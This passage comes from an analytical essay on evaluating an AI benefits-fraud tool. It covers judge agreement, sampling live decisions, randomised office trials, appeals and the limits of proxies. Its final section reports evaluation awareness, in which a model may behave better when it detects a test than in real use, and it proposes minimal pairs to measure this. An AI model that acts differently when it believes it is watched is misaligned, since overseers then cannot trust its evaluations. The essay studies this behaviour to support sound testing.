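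The people deciding should include both former representatives of claimants and former agency staff, and each should work alone at first, without seeing the tool's answers. For each file, they record a verdict, the element it depends on, and their reasons. They can then discuss their disagreements. Some will be slips, but others will persist because the rule supports both answers, and the evaluator should record both as defensible, as the Reddit audit did. The evaluator should report the tool's results on those files in a separate column, because a tool that never flags anyone could pass most of them.

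Evaluators often don't report how much their judges agreed. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers on the evaluation of AI agents and found that 26 gave no measure of agreement corrected for chance. Caban chose the papers to illustrate common problems, so the share across the field may differ. For scores that decide whether a system complies with a rule, Caban proposes a minimum of 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. This target is sensible for plain cases, but applying it to every case would encourage the agency to delete the difficult ones.

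Caban also argues that errors at different stages compound. If an evaluation keeps 70% of its validity when the tasks are written, 80% when users are simulated and 75% when answers are scored, it keeps 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 42% overall. This rule of thumb assumes that the losses are independent. If they may not be, and the percentages are shares of sound cases, the limits given earlier for the elements of a norm put the result anywhere from 25% to 70%.

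Before testing the fraud tool, the agency should try some crude tools on the same files. Caban cites a study in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of a benchmark's airline booking tasks. Chen and colleagues trained simple programs on surface features such as length and punctuation, and the programs picked the preferred answer in 55% to 67% of pairs from four public datasets, where guessing would give 50%. If a program that flags every file over 20 pages does almost as well as the fraud tool, the test provides little evidence of whether the fraud tool applies the rule.

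### Testing conduct in realistic use

Even if every flag were correct, that wouldn't show that caseworkers check the evidence or read claimants' replies. The agency can put invented files into the caseworkers' normal queue and record what they do. An evaluator would check whether the caseworker opened the payslip before confirming a flag, whether the letter gave the real grounds, and whether the payment continued until the caseworker had considered the reply. The files should include some wrong flags, to see whether anyone rejects them, and caseworkers should have their usual workload.

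A trial run of this kind can't show whether the tool changed anything, because officials may have skipped the same checks before they had it. To test that, the agency could randomly assign some offices to use the tool and compare how often the two groups open unlawful reviews. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for such experiments and lists problems that are particularly common with AI, such as people in the comparison group using the tool unofficially or the supplier updating the model halfway through. The agency should therefore randomise whole offices, because colleagues share information, and keep the same version of the tool throughout.

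The result would apply to those offices and that version. Under the guidelines, researchers should state which people, tasks and settings a result covers, and use a strict significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims.

### How many live decisions to check

Invented files can't reveal how often breaches occur in practice. To estimate that, the evaluator draws past decisions at random and has qualified people check each against the full rule. As in the speed limiter example, if a share *p* of all decisions breach it, the chance of finding none in *n* random decisions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence:

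*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

With 300 decisions and no breaches, the 95% upper confidence limit on the breach rate is about 1%. At that rate, a million decisions would include breaches affecting about 10,000 people. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 decisions without a breach. One breach among 300 decisions raises the limit to about 1.6%, and three raise it to about 2.6%.

These limits assume that the reviewers recognise every breach they see. If they catch only 80%, a clean sample of 300 is consistent with a breach rate of up to about 1.24%, or 12,400 people. The evaluator can estimate the reviewers' catch rate by mixing in some files with known breaches.

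A single random sample can also miss the decisions that do the most harm. If the tool flags 20,000 of the million claims, a sample of 300 would contain about six flagged claims. Even if all six flags were lawful, that would be compatible with up to 39% of flags being unlawful. The agency should instead draw 300 flagged claims and 300 others. If it finds no breaches in either sample, the upper limits are about 200 wrongly flagged claimants and 9,800 claims that it should have reviewed but didn't. It should report these numbers separately because a wrongful flag can leave someone unable to pay the rent, while a missed review costs the agency money.

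Comparing groups takes far more cases. Suppose 2% of flags on citizens and 3% of flags on foreign residents are wrongful. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, the agency would need to check about 3,800 flagged claims in each group. A few hundred decisions can't support a claim of equal treatment, though the pairs on nationality would give some direct evidence.

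The evaluator has to choose the sample size and the failure rule together. If a single breach in a sample of 300 decisions counts as failure, a tool with a true breach rate of 0.2% will fail about 45% of the time. If the agency checks 920 decisions and allows up to four breaches, the same tool will pass about 96% of the time, while one with a true rate of 1% will pass only about 5% of the time. This allowance applies only to the claim about the overall rate, and the agency still has to correct each breach.

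Setting the pass criterion beforehand prevents the agency from repeating the test until it gets the result it wants. A tool with a 1% breach rate has a 5% chance of showing no breaches in a sample of 300, but about a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts. The agency should also say beforehand that any confirmed effect of nationality counts as failure, whatever the average, because the rule being tested forbids it outright.

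### Outcomes and appeals

Appeals can reveal faults that a random sample is too small to find, but they are a poor basis for estimating an error rate, as are complaints about blocked uploads. Suppose 400 of the 20,000 flagged claimants appeal and 200 win. This establishes only that 200 flags were wrong and 200 were right, so without other evidence, the share of wrongful flags among all 20,000 could be anywhere from 1% to 99%. People who are ill, who don't understand the letter or who have lost their papers may be the least likely to appeal and the most likely to have a good case.

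The agency can make better use of appeals by following everyone in its random sample, whether or not they appealed, and offering them help to challenge the decision. It should also turn each successful appeal into a test case. If a tribunal finds that a claimant's employer reported the wrong month, the evaluator can write a pair of cases, one with that error and one without, and look for the same error in other files.

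Following people also shows whether correct flags achieve what the agency wants. A higher rate of correct flags is like a surrogate endpoint in medicine, since it doesn't by itself show that the agency recovers more money or leaves fewer honest claimants without income.

### Every test is a proxy

The evaluation itself relies on proxies. It treats a lawyer's verdict as the correct application of the rule, a file as an accurate record of what the claimant did, and 300 decisions as representative of a million. A second panel of lawyers could check the first panel's verdicts, but its own verdicts would need checking too.

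Proxies become less reliable when people have a reason to optimize for them. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, describe how popular benchmarks become accepted standards that companies compete to beat. They quote Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the company's team had used different models for different benchmarks to improve Llama 4's results. The benefits agency can guard against this by testing the version it actually uses and keeping some test cases secret from the supplier.

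Using independent tests also helps, because a fault then goes undetected only if every test misses it. Suppose each of three tests has a 20% chance of missing a serious fault. If the misses are independent, all three will miss it 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. If all three rely on the same wrong reading of "knowingly", that chance could stay at 20%. Desai and colleagues' finding about scoring formats suggests that tests built alike may share weaknesses. The agency would probably learn more from minimal pairs, a review of live files and interviews with claimants than from three sets of multiple-choice questions.

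Unlike further tests, the right to contest a decision lets a claimant produce a letter that the agency never scanned, or argue that the agency has misread its own rule. A tribunal can then correct the reading on which all the tests depend. But many people never appeal, and tribunals make mistakes, as one did about when Chaplin earned his pay. A final court ruling ends the dispute because the court has the authority to end it, but the ruling may still be wrong.

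Thermometers also have to be checked against other instruments, but we trust them because those that work on quite different physical principles give nearly the same reading. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often don't agree even roughly on which models are better. Tests of compliance are still worth running, but whoever reports the results should name the assumptions that nobody has checked, starting with who decided what the rule means.

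### When a model recognises a test

A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave better in the test than in real use. In December, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that in 96% of cases, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended.

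A model can consider that it might be under evaluation without acting on that thought. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits, which looked for signs of this awareness inside the model. In 43% of transcripts, the signs were strong enough for Anthropic's scoring system to link them to a concrete choice the model made. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

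Minimal pairs can help measure whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test. The evaluator gives the model the same task with and without signs of a test, such as a claimant called "Test User 3", and compares the results. Both versions may contain signs that the evaluator overlooked, so finding no difference is only modest evidence that the model behaves the same way outside tests. The random sample of live decisions is a better safeguard, because the model made those decisions before anyone chose them for checking. If the fraud tool is a fixed scoring formula, it can't detect a test, but caseworkers who know they are being watched may still take more care than usual.

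### What each kind of evidence supports

The table lists the strongest claim each kind of evidence can support by itself. None of the kinds listed supports the claim that the system would comply in every case, including untested ones.

| Evidence | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| High agreement with existing labels | The system reproduces those labels on similar cases |
| No failures on minimal pairs for one element | The system lacks the particular weaknesses tested |
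| Good results on cases for every element, decided by qualified people with reasons | The system usually reaches defensible verdicts on the kinds of case they wrote |
| A realistic trial run with staff | The system and its users followed the procedure under those conditions |
| A randomised comparison | The tool caused the measured difference in the settings studied |
| No breaches in 300 random live decisions | At 95% confidence, the breach rate in that period was below about 1%, if the reviewers could recognise every breach |
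| The same sample, with reliable records of the grounds and the procedure | The same limit applies to decisions made on the wrong grounds or by the wrong procedure |
| Successful appeals | At least those decisions were wrong |
| A final court ruling | That decision was lawful or unlawful, and later tests should use the court's reading of the rule |
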